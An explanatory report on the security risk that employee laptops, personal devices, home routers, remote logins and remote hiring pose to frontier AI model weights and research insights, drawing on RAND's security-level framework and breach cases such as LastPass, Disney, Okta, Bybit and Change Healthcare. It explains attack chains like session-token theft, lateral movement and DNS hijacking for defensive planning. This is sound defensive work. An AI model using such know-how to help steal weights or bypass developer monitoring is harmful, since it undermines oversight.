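# Employee home devices and remote work as a security risk for frontier AI models

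## What an attacker can reach through an employee's device

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, keep those models on guarded servers. People who work on the models connect from laptops and phones, which security staff call endpoints, in offices, homes, hotels and conference halls. Some endpoints are managed devices, which the employer owns and configures, and can update, inspect or wipe remotely. Others are personal devices, which employees own and also use for work, a practice called "bring your own device" (BYOD). An attacker who takes over either kind can often act as its user and reach whatever that person can reach. The damage depends largely on what the attacker wants.

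### Weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) once the weights are in hand. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explains in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

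Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They matter because their gains compound. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to profit from stolen insights, which is mostly not the case with stolen weights. But a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

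A frontier model's weights are a file that runs to terabytes, and few people need to read all of it, since most work goes through software that sends the model a question and returns its answer. A company can therefore keep every copy on a few closely watched servers. Insights are harder to confine because they are in code on developers' drives, in design documents, chat logs and slides, on screens, and in the heads of everyone who has to apply them. Participants in RAND's second study remarked that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

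### From the device to the theft

Nevo describes the usual route to the weights. An attacker sends an employee a message, or lures the employee to a website, and runs code on the employee's computer. From there the attacker hops to the company's servers, finds the ones that hold the weights, copies them and sends the copy out. The weights need never have been on the laptop. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the evidence for each link in this chain comes from attacks on other kinds of company. (Meta's Llama in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024 did leak, but through people to whom the companies had handed the files.)

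An attacker first needs a way in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarised the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the intrusions, by voice phishing in 11% and by email phishing in 6%. In voice phishing, a caller talks someone, often the IT help desk, into granting access. None of these figures measures how many intrusions began on employee devices. Some of the exploits hit routers, or the equipment behind a VPN, the encrypted connection that joins a remote device to a company's internal network, and a caller who persuades a help desk to reset a login doesn't need access to an employee's laptop.

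An attacker who controls a device next looks for credentials, such as passwords, keys or certificates, that prove identity to a system. Multifactor authentication (MFA) is meant to make a stolen password useless by requiring a second proof, such as a phone prompt or a hardware key. But after a successful login, the service stores a session token on the device, a short code that keeps the user signed in. Okta, which sells login systems, explains in *Signing in without actually signing in* that a valid token may give access to the account without the password or the MFA challenge.

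Criminals now trade such tokens in bulk because of infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords, tokens and files and sends them to the attacker. Biometric Update's *Credential theft compounded in 2025 says new data from recorded future* reports that the security firm Recorded Future indexed 276 million stolen credentials with session cookies (a common form of token) in 2025, 31% of all the credentials it traced to malware. That count covers the whole internet, and nobody has published a figure for AI companies. A stolen cookie works only while the session stays active, so Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* recommends shorter sessions for high-risk applications.

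With the token, the attacker can act as the employee. Most employees' accounts do not give direct access to the weights, so the attacker has to move to more valuable systems, which security staff call lateral movement. For example, the attacker might find a key that someone pasted in a chat channel and use it to get into a code repository or an administrator's account. Intruders tend to have time for this. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median was 122 days when the intruders were spies or North Korean IT workers. Criminals who specialise in breaking in also often pass the access on to a second group. Kutscher put the median time for that hand-off at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

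The size of the weights helps the defender when an attacker tries to copy them, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and block than a few pages of text. An attacker who wants research insights can skip most of the steps needed to steal weights. The code, notes and chat history may already be on the first laptop the attacker compromises, and the useful information may fit in one photograph of its screen.

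### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

How far an attacker gets along this chain depends on skill, money and patience. RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale sorts attackers by what they can put into a single operation. Its security levels (SL) sort protections for model weights by the class of attacker they can withstand, and the insight security levels (ISL) in the 2026 study do the same for insights. The numbers match across the scales, so SL3 and ISL3 both mean protection that can withstand OC3 attackers.

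| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | What a system at the same SL or ISL should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks on anyone exposed | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets | Likely thwart most such efforts |
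| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Likely thwart most standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

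Insiders are at level 3, although they have far less money and skill than a syndicate, because they start with access and because defending against either costs about the same. The levels are cumulative, and an ISL also presupposes adequate protection of the weights. A company need not aim for the same level on both scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks its weights are the likelier target.

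The last column doesn't give a percentage for "likely". At levels 2 and 4 it covers only "most" operations, and at level 5 it offers only a claim that someone could plausibly make. The safest reading is that each entry describes a single operation, since RAND defined its estimates of attackers' chances that way and warned that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. With a hypothetical defence that stops nine operations in ten, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can mount more than 100 operations a year at OC4, across all their targets.

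Both scales rest on expert judgement. For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it was meant to stop. The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. It lists 44 vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new. The researchers compared the experts' ratings of attackers with their ratings of defences, and adjusted levels that came out too weak or too strong.

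The experts agreed fairly well about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In the interview, Nevo mentions more optimistic experts, who believed that standard industry practice protects a company against even the most capable states. Nevo thinks the evidence refutes that claim, and that the opposite claim, that nothing can stop such attackers, is slightly overstated. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Policy writers can rely on the lower levels with some confidence, but the upper ones are better treated as informed guesses.

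### Why the number of devices matters

Suppose that each device has a 1% chance per year of falling to an attacker. The figure is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each device then escapes with probability 0.99, and if their fates are independent, all n of them escape with probability 0.99^n. The chance that attackers get at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

which is about 4% for 4 people with one device each, 39% for 50, and nearly 100% for 1,000. It passes one half at 69 devices. To hold the yearly chance to 10%, a company with 50 devices would have to bring the risk per device down to about 0.2%, and a company with 1,000 devices to about 0.01%. Nevo applies the same formula to people. If a chief executive has 50 employees who can read the weights, and is 98% sure of each one's loyalty, the chance that at least one leaks them is still almost two in three.

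The formula assumes that every device has the same fixed risk. That may be tolerable for infostealers, which infect whoever clicks. An attacker who wants one company's weights will target the employees with the most access and try again after each failure. If the attacker has a 20% chance against each of the top four, the chance of compromising at least one is 59%, compared with the 4% the formula gave using a 1% risk. Limiting access to a few employees helps much less once the attacker knows who they are.

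The risks to different devices are also not independent. In a supply chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software or equipment they install and trust. The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, put hidden access into 18,000 organisations through one vendor's software updates, and the attackers then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention. If each device's whole 1% annual risk came from a shared cause like this, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1% a year however many devices the company had, but all of them would be compromised at once. With 1,000 devices, the expected number of compromised devices is ten a year whether the risks are independent or shared, but a company that plans for one infected laptop at a time is not ready for every device to be compromised together.

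An attacker who compromises a device must still complete the remaining steps of the attack to steal anything. At a company with thousands of staff, however, at least one device is almost certain to be compromised within a few years, on almost any realistic estimate of the risk per device. Real organisations are breached at similar rates. A 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, found that 55% of organisations had suffered at least one identity-related compromise in the previous 12 months. Protecting the weights therefore depends mostly on stopping attackers at the later steps and limiting the number of devices that offer a route towards the weights. Limiting that number is much harder for insights, because nearly every researcher's device offers a route to them.

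### Remote work and human intelligence

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that distributed work brings weaknesses of its own. Laptops with research code travel to conferences, and a burglar or spy can enter a home office or hotel room far more easily than a guarded building. Strangers can read screens in a shared workspace, and reading screens is not hard even in ordinary companies. The study cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers picked up sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. Remote staff also can't turn to a colleague across the desk and ask whether they sent an odd request.

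The experts in the same study consistently ranked human intelligence, rather than devices, as the largest risk. This category covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates and conversations steered so that a researcher unknowingly gives something away. Much of the worry was about carelessness, such as an employee saying too much at a conference. The ranking comes from 20 people and concerns insights, which, unlike weights, can leak through conversation. But the 2024 study of weights also found agreement about the risk from insiders, and even a perfectly secured laptop does not stop a researcher from explaining a training method over dinner. The two risks overlap on the company's own systems. RAND argued that measures against disloyal staff, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights, also work against an outsider who has taken over an employee's device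 and poses as its owner.

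## Breaches that began on a personal computer or account

### The LastPass breach of 2022

In August 2022, only four engineers at LastPass, which sells a password manager, had a key needed to unlock the backups of its customers' data. An attacker got the key through one engineer's home computer. The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass £1,228,283. The regulator relied heavily on what LastPass told it.

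LastPass customers keep their passwords in an encrypted vault that only their master password opens. The company stored backups of these vaults, along with names, addresses and other account data, in storage it rented from Amazon. Reading a backup required an Amazon access key and a storage key. LastPass kept the storage key encrypted in its source code, so a thief also needed a third key to decrypt it. Four LastPass engineers had that third key in the LastPass vaults they used for work passwords.

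The attacker first took over a software developer's company laptop. LastPass never established how, because the attacker had covered their tracks and a scheduled operating-system upgrade fell in the same period. After the developer logged in as usual with a password and MFA, the attacker used that login to reach LastPass's development systems and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. These contained some credentials in readable form, and the encrypted storage key. On 11 August Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert because the developer's account had tried commands it had no permission to run, and LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day. LastPass had not banned keeping credentials in source code, and it later bought a scanning tool to find them.

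LastPass replaced the readable credentials and, between 16 and 18 August, the Amazon access keys. It believed the storage key was safe because a thief could not decrypt it without getting into one of the four vaults. Changing that key immediately and re-encrypting the backups with the new one would probably have made the stolen copy useless. LastPass eventually changed it during a six-week rebuild of the development systems.

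The attack on one of the four engineers had begun on 12 August, the day the formal investigation opened. LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that information stolen in the first intrusion helped the attacker identify targets for the second, though the ICO saw no proof that the same person or group was behind both. When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users wherever they find a risk. LastPass had already restricted this key to four people, and the attacker could tell from that short list whom to target.

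The engineer worked in DevOps, which means running the systems a company uses to build and deploy its software. The engineer's personal desktop computer at home also ran Plex Media Server, a program for streaming films and music. LastPass confirmed that the program was an old, unpatched version and that the attacker used a known flaw (quoted in Palant, 2023). According to *LastPass hack caused by an unpatched Plex software on an employee’s PC* (Paganini, 2023), the flaw dated from 2020 and worked only for someone who already had access to the server owner's Plex account. How the attacker got that access is unknown. An update would have fixed the flaw, but LastPass could not install one on a computer it did not manage. On a company device, it could have blocked Plex.

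Through Plex, the attacker installed a keylogger, malware that records what someone types. The engineer opened the work vault on the same computer, so the keylogger could record the master password. The engineer had linked the work vault to a free personal one, as LastPass staff commonly did, so one master password opened both. With separate passwords, the attacker would have had to stay hidden until the engineer next opened the work vault. The ICO thought LastPass should have required staff to keep the two vaults separate, but accepted that this might not have prevented the theft.

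Multi-factor authentication (MFA) did not prevent the breach either. The keylogger caught the password "after the employee authenticated with MFA", according to LastPass, quoted in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer*. The ICO explains that the attacker then logged in from elsewhere using a stolen trusted-device cookie, a token that marks a device as known so that the service no longer requires a second proof. If LastPass had required a hardware key every time someone opened one of these four vaults, with no remembered devices, that login would have failed. But the attacker would still have had access to the engineer's computer, where malware could copy whatever appeared once the engineer had opened the vault.

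A simpler rule, that staff could open their work vaults only on company devices, would have done more. LastPass already required a company laptop, a VPN and MFA for remote access to its internal network. But the vaults were a cloud service that staff could open in a browser on any computer, so those requirements did not protect the keys stored in them. The ICO found that LastPass should have applied the simpler rule to at least the senior staff who held such keys. This would have "significantly reduced" the risk but not removed it, because the first intrusion had happened on a company laptop.

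The attacker opened the engineer's vault on 19, 20 and 22 August, and exported its contents on 20 August, two days after LastPass finished replacing its Amazon access keys. The new keys were evidently in the vault too, so replacing the old ones did not keep this attacker out. The ICO reports that Amazon's logs show the attacker copying data between 19 August and 22 September. A LastPass document quoted by Palant dates the copying of the customer databases to 8–22 September. Either way, the theft lasted about two weeks or more, and the attacker needed only valid keys. Those would not have been enough if LastPass had allowed downloads only from its own servers, or had required a second person to approve them. A limit on outbound data might have slowed the copying or drawn attention to it.

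Amazon's monitoring service raised its first alert about this second theft on 15 October, 64 days after the attacker entered the home computer and 23 days after the copying ended. The attacker had imitated the engineer's normal activity and set off the alert only by trying something outside it. LastPass's monitoring staff forwarded the alert to an email list that reached one LastPass director and a team at GoTo, the business from which LastPass was separating. Nobody was sure whose job it was to respond. The security team did not learn of the alerts until 2 November. Toubba dates the last sign of the attacker to 26 October, a week earlier.

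A correct mailing list would have let LastPass cut off the intruder sooner, but it would not have protected the backups. Protecting them required an alarm for ordinary-looking downloads from a valid account, which is much harder to build without causing many false alarms.

*Stolen LastPass backups enable crypto theft through 2025* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attacker took backups of roughly 30 million LastPass vaults. Each vault's security depends on its owner's master password, which a thief with a copy of the vault can keep guessing for years. The cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs found that thieves were still cracking vaults and emptying their owners' wallets in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that US federal agents had linked a $150 million theft in January 2024 to the stolen vaults.

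The ICO saw no evidence in its own investigation that anyone had decrypted a vault, and it did not consider the vaults when it rated the seriousness of the breach as low. That rating looks lenient in light of the American court filing. Stolen model weights would be less protected than the vaults were, because an attacker who took both the weights and their decryption key would not need to guess a master password.

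### Files, saved passwords and tokens

In the LastPass case, the work had moved onto a private device. Often something smaller moves, such as a folder of files or a password saved in a browser.

Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), took home classified material, on paper and in digital form, between 2010 and March 2015. According to the US Justice Department, he pleaded guilty in December 2017 and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison in September 2018. Former NSA director Mike Rogers told the court in a letter that the exposure had forced the agency to abandon important initiatives at great cost.

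It is less certain how far the files travelled from there. Press reports said that Russian hackers had found them through Kaspersky antivirus software on the home computer. Kaspersky denied helping anyone. It said its software had flagged NSA tools as malware on a customer's computer, and that the same computer had been infected with other malware from a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Login controls would not have stopped Pho, since he was entitled to see the files. The NSA needed to keep the information from leaving the building, which is hard when it is on paper and nearly impossible when people remember it.

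The 2024 Disney breach relied on an employee's saved passwords. According to the Justice Department, Ryan Kramer, a Californian, posted a program online that purported to generate AI art but contained malware. A Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer, which gave Kramer access to the account where the employee stored personal and work passwords. He used them to enter Disney's Slack, its staff chat system, and in May 2024 downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels. The employee later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the password manager was not protected by multi-factor authentication. That protection, or a Slack login that worked only from managed devices, would have blocked this route into Slack.

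More than a terabyte left Disney through one employee's chat account, and no public report suggests that anyone at the company noticed before Kramer contacted the employee in July. That matters for anyone guarding model weights, because defenders expect the size of a frontier model to give a thief away. Because the stolen material was chat, the same theft at an AI company could also have exposed algorithmic insights.

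The November 2023 root-cause report from Okta, which provides login services, describes an employee who had signed in to a personal Google account in Chrome on a company-managed laptop. Chrome saved the username and password of a service account (an account meant for software rather than a person) to that Google account. Okta thought that an attacker had then most likely compromised the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

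The attacker used the password to read files belonging to 134 customers in Okta's customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. Some were browser recordings that customers had sent for troubleshooting. These contained live session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five of the customers. Okta later blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. It also offered customers a way to tie administrators' session tokens to a network location, which makes a copied token less useful elsewhere.

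Attackers used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts other companies' data. DomainTools, a security vendor, puts the number of affected organisations at about 165. Mandiant, which investigated in 2024, traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials and found no break-in at Snowflake. About four in five of the accounts the attackers used had already appeared in infostealer records or other leaks. The oldest infection dated from November 2020, so some passwords still worked more than three years after malware stole them. The accounts did not have multi-factor authentication. In several investigations, the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for games and pirated software. A contractor may work for several clients, so one infected computer can give attackers access to accounts at all of them.

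| Case | What crossed between work and private life | Where the attacker probably found it | Control that would have addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pho | Files | Home computer | Checks on what staff carry out |
| Disney | Saved passwords | Password manager used on a home computer | MFA on the password manager; Slack on managed devices only |
| Okta | A saved service-account password | Personal Google account or personal device | No personal browser profiles on company laptops |
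| Snowflake customers | Saved passwords | Infostealer records, some from contractors' computers | MFA; regular password changes |
| LastPass | The device itself, with a typed password and a trusted-device cookie | Home computer | Work vaults on managed devices only |

A rule that staff may work only on managed devices would have stopped the LastPass attack at the home computer, provided the vault had blocked other devices. A login system that rejected unknown devices could have protected Disney and many of the Snowflake customers just as well, regardless of their written policies. A managed-device rule would have done nothing about Pho. At Okta, the employee was already using a managed laptop, so the company had to check what data the browser was sending from it.

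Attackers can also steal tokens from places other than an employee's device. In the LastPass case the useful token came from a home computer, but in the Okta case the tokens were in files that customers had uploaded. Besides keeping sessions short, a company can use tokens that work only on the device that received them.

### How common this route is

Every year the telecoms company Verizon pools breach data from almost a hundred contributors, among them incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the short version of its latest Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers exploited a software flaw to get in in 31% of cases, and used stolen credentials in 13%. Those shares leave out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders' misuse, and count only the cases where the way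 in is known. It is the first edition in which flaws lead. Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change of method, as Security Point Break (2026) points out, because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. (Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone.)

Neither percentage measures how many breaches began on a private computer. Someone classifying the second LastPass intrusion could count it as an exploited flaw, because the attacker used a flaw in Plex, although a stolen master password opened the vault. The Disney breach would count as stolen credentials, but so would an attack that guessed a password on a company server and involved no employee device. The rise of exploited flaws is therefore weak evidence that home computers matter less. Where they run old software that nobody patches, it may even suggest that they matter more. Companies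 fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, and the median full fix took 43 days. Home users have no security team to remind them to update, and the LastPass engineer's copy of Plex was about two years out of date.

Stolen credentials also matter after the first entry. SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for stolen credentials, relays from Verizon's full report that they played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches. It also relays that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, half of them within 95 days of it. SpyCloud treats such leaks as an early warning of ransomware, but the same data show that leaked staff credentials are routine. Small organisations had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones 20. Seven leaks spread evenly over a year come about 52 days apart,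 so a typical organisation would have had one in the 95 days before any date, whether or not an attack followed. The data don't show how often a leak leads to a breach.

The previous year's edition of Verizon's report gives the most direct figure on unmanaged devices. In the infostealer records it examined, 46% of the infected computers that held company logins were unmanaged, and these held both private and work credentials. They were probably a mix of permitted BYOD machines and computers on which staff ignored the rules. Company management evidently doesn't guarantee protection either, since the other 54% of the infected computers were managed. Similarly, 40% of the infections SpyCloud recovered in 2025 were on devices with antivirus or other endpoint protection installed. That share is weak evidence of how well the protection works, because it depends on how many computers had such software.

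Access obtained this way is also cheap. SpyCloud reports that criminals who specialise in break-ins sell access through an ordinary account for around $700 and through an administrator's account for around $1,300. Even an amateur on RAND's scale of attackers, with at most $1,000 to spend, can afford the ordinary account and so start well past the point where amateurs would normally struggle. Defences designed around that scale should assume that some amateurs will buy access.

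These samples are most useful to AI companies as an indication of the background threat. There is no obvious reason why AI researchers' families, contractors or home computers would be exempt from infostealers. A company with thousands of staff should probably expect leaked credentials every year, as other large organisations do.

The samples are much weaker evidence about targeted theft. Verizon sorts victims by industry, and an AI developer could fall under "Information", where espionage was a motive in 16% of breaches, or under "Professional", where it was 5%. The executive summary doesn't break down ways of entry for either industry. Nearly half of all the breaches involved ransomware, whose operators have to reveal themselves to get paid, but a spy who copies weights or research notes has good reason to stay hidden, so the theft may never be counted. Public cases at AI companies, such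 as the compromise of employee devices at OpenAI in 2026, are far too few to estimate a rate.

Case histories like LastPass's show how these breaches happen much better than the surveys do, but they are also biased, because investigators write up the attacks that worked. Nobody knows how many engineers' home computers have had a keylogger that never recorded a useful password.

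## Breaches through remote sessions, home networks and remote hiring

A company that keeps all its work on managed devices still has staff logging in from outside the building over networks it doesn't run, and perhaps some staff whom nobody at the company has met in person. Attackers have gained extensive access to company systems through remote logins and remote hiring, but there is much less evidence about home networks.

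### Stolen sessions: Bybit and Safe{Wallet}

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. According to Calcalist's *Israeli cyber firm Sygnia cracks Bybit hack, revealing flaw behind $1.5B theft*, the security firm Sygnia found that the attack came through Safe{Wallet}, an outside service that Bybit used to approve transfers, and not through Bybit's own systems. Several Bybit employees had to sign each transfer, so that no single thief or dishonest employee could move the money.

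The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to earlier that month, when someone tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer and compromised the developer's workstation. Safe blamed a North Korean group. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes a statement in which Safe said the attackers had hijacked session tokens for AWS, the Amazon cloud service that held Safe's code, to bypass MFA.

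heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, which relays Mandiant's preliminary findings, reports that Safe required anyone working on its AWS configuration to pass an MFA check every 12 hours. The developer passed these checks as normal, and malware on the laptop probably copied the resulting token. The attackers tried several times to create their own AWS account and failed, so they depended on the developer's tokens and had to work around the developer's hours. This would also have made their activity look more ordinary in the logs.

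A stronger second factor would not have helped, because even a hardware key checks the user only at login. Shorter sessions would have helped a little. A token stolen at a random moment has six hours left on average in a 12-hour session and 30 minutes in a one-hour session, but malware that stays on the laptop can take the next token. Accepting tokens only from Safe's network addresses would probably have helped more. Mandiant had often seen this group use ExpressVPN, a commercial service that hides where a user connects from, and AWS could have refused such connections. The attackers would then have had to work through the developer's laptop, which is slower and gives the defender more to notice.

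On 17 February the attackers added malicious code to Safe's website. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the code altered the page where customers approve transactions. Four days later, Bybit staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the money went to the attackers. Two minutes after that, the attackers put the clean code back, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

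The signers were real Bybit employees and their signatures were valid. But they all relied on the same altered page, so more signers would not have provided an independent check. Two-person authorisation for model weights would have the same weakness if both people read the request on a page that one compromised developer can change. The second person needs another way to see what the system is about to do. An egress limit would not have caught this attack either, since the attackers' crucial step was inserting a small amount of code and they didn't need to copy out anything large.

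### Remote logins: Twitter and Change Healthcare

Hackers broke into Twitter in July 2020 using only phone calls and a fake web page. New York's financial regulator investigated because they had taken over the accounts of cryptocurrency firms as well as public figures. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* summarises the regulator's findings. The callers claimed to be from Twitter's IT department, calling about a VPN problem. They sent employees to a site that looked identical to the real VPN login page and recorded what the employees typed.

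Employees believed the callers because everyone was working over the VPN and it often broke. The callers also seem to have looked up employees' job titles and duties beforehand. They persuaded four employees, according to Alicyn Cooley's article for New York University School of Law's compliance programme. The weaknesses the regulator identified included a failure to deal with the risks of the sudden move to mass remote work, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020).

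Many kinds of MFA are weak against this trick. The attacker can enter the password on the real site while the employee is still on the phone, and the employee reads out the code or approves the prompt because they expect to be logging in. A hardware key would block the login because it responds only to the genuine web address. A VPN that rejected computers the company did not manage would also have made the stolen passwords useless on the attackers' own machines. The cheapest defence is a rule that staff hang up and call the help desk on a number they already have. It needs no equipment, but people have to follow it even when they are busy and the VPN really is broken. Mandiant's 2025 figures for voice phishing show that the method still works.

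On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to break into Change Healthcare, which processes payments and claims for much of the American health system. They entered through a Citrix portal that let staff open a company desktop remotely and had no MFA. They then moved to other systems, copied data and, nine days after getting in, launched ransomware that locked the company out of its own systems. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, gave this account to Congress in his written *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024).

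Witty decided to pay the ransom, a reported $22 million according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare incident caused by compromised Citrix credentials*. The recovery team replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data centre network. Witty's testimony doesn't explain where the criminals got the credentials. They could have come from an infostealer on someone's home computer, a phishing email or a password reused from another site.

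UnitedHealth already required MFA company-wide, according to the news site ArcaMax, so improving the written policy would not have prevented the breach. The company needed to find every system that allowed remote login and check that it required MFA, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Acquisitions make this harder because the buyer inherits systems that its own staff did not set up.

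The case also matters for companies that plan to use virtual desktops to keep sensitive files off laptops. The files stay in the data centre, but if only a password protects the virtual desktop, a thief with that password gets a working computer inside the company's network without having to infect the employee's laptop.

The criminals copied the data before they launched the ransomware, and Witty describes no response by the company before 21 February. A thief who only copied the data might therefore have gone unnoticed.

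### What control of a home router gives an attacker

Traffic from a laptop at home passes through a router that the employer usually doesn't manage. Websites and VPNs encrypt most of this traffic, so an attacker who controls the router can't normally read it, but can influence where the laptop connects.

A home router normally assigns each device a domain name system (DNS) server, which turns a website's name into a computer's numeric address. If an attacker changes this setting on the router, every laptop and phone that relies on it sends its lookups to the attacker's server instead. The attacker can then return correct addresses and record which sites people visit, or send a device to a fake copy of a login page.

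Russian military intelligence, the GRU, has done this on a large scale. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026), a warning issued in April with the NSA and partners from 15 other countries, dates the campaign to at least 2024. The unit responsible, called APT28 or Forest Blizzard, used known flaws to take over home and small-office routers, including TP-Link models. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) reports that the campaign affected more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* cites a larger count by the network company Lumen, which found more than 18,000 internet addresses in at least 120 countries. The two counts measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

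The Justice Department says GRU officers attacked routers indiscriminately, then used an automated filter to pick out the DNS requests worth intercepting. According to *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026), an advisory from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the attackers' DNS servers looked for names containing terms linked to particular services, often email or login pages, and answered other requests correctly. Attackers using this method could compromise an AI researcher's home router by chance. The laptop's requests for the company's login page would then reveal where the researcher works.

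For the targets they selected, the attackers gave false addresses for services such as Outlook on the web. Encryption still provided some protection, because the attackers' server could not present the digital certificate that proves a site is genuine, so the user's browser displayed a warning. Microsoft and the FBI both say the attackers could intercept traffic only if the user clicked past the warning. People who did so could expose their passwords, emails and session tokens. Krebs on Security (2026) points out that with the tokens, the attackers did not have to trick anyone into revealing a code. They also put no malware on the victims' devices, so antivirus software had no malicious file to find. Microsoft recommends looking for unexpected changes to a computer's DNS settings instead.

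Hardware keys protect the login but not the session that follows. If a logged-in employee clicks past a certificate warning, the browser may send the attacker a valid session token.

An employer can remove that choice by configuring browsers on managed devices to stop users from clicking past certificate warnings. It can also require an always-on VPN that also carries DNS requests, so that the router handles little more than an encrypted stream to one address. Neither setting is easy to enforce on a personal device. The NCSC says attackers can intercept connections from desktop applications as well as browsers, so the company also has to check how its other software handles a bad certificate.

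The FBI advises employers to review how remote staff reach sensitive data, and to consider incentives for replacing outdated personal equipment. A new router is cheap compared with most security measures. In April 2026 the FBI also used a court order to reset the DNS settings on hijacked routers in the United States, where the campaign had reached more than 23 states. An owner can undo that repair with a factory reset. Old equipment that no longer gets updates will also be vulnerable to new flaws.

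An attacker who sends traffic through an employee's hijacked router can also make a login from abroad appear to come from the employee's home. That would defeat an alarm for logins from unusual places and weaken any rule that ties a session token to a network location. Microsoft says Forest Blizzard uses hijacked equipment to hide while it spies on further targets. But neither Microsoft nor the NCSC describes the group entering an employer's systems through an employee's own router, and the NCSC notes that logins with the stolen data may come from other servers.

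No public case appears to show a home-router compromise leading to a major theft from a company. In the 2026 campaign, Microsoft observed the attackers only collecting information, although this included content intercepted from organisations in government, IT, telecommunications and energy. The victims it describes most specifically are at least three government organisations in Africa, where the interception involved the organisations' own servers.

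The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Home routers keep few records, so a company that found a stolen token in use would struggle to trace the theft to a router. It would probably attribute the breach to stolen credentials. Attackers also have easier methods, such as phoning staff. Home routers are probably a secondary risk for a company whose laptops always use a VPN and reject bad certificates. They matter more where staff work on personal devices or where the browser is the only protection.

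### Workers under false identities

An attacker who gets a remote job at the company does not need to steal a login, because the employer provides an account, a laptop and directions to the files. North Korea has done this for years, mainly to earn money. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities and send their wages home. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers* cites a US Treasury estimate that such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, and describes a warning that 11 governments issued in July 2026.

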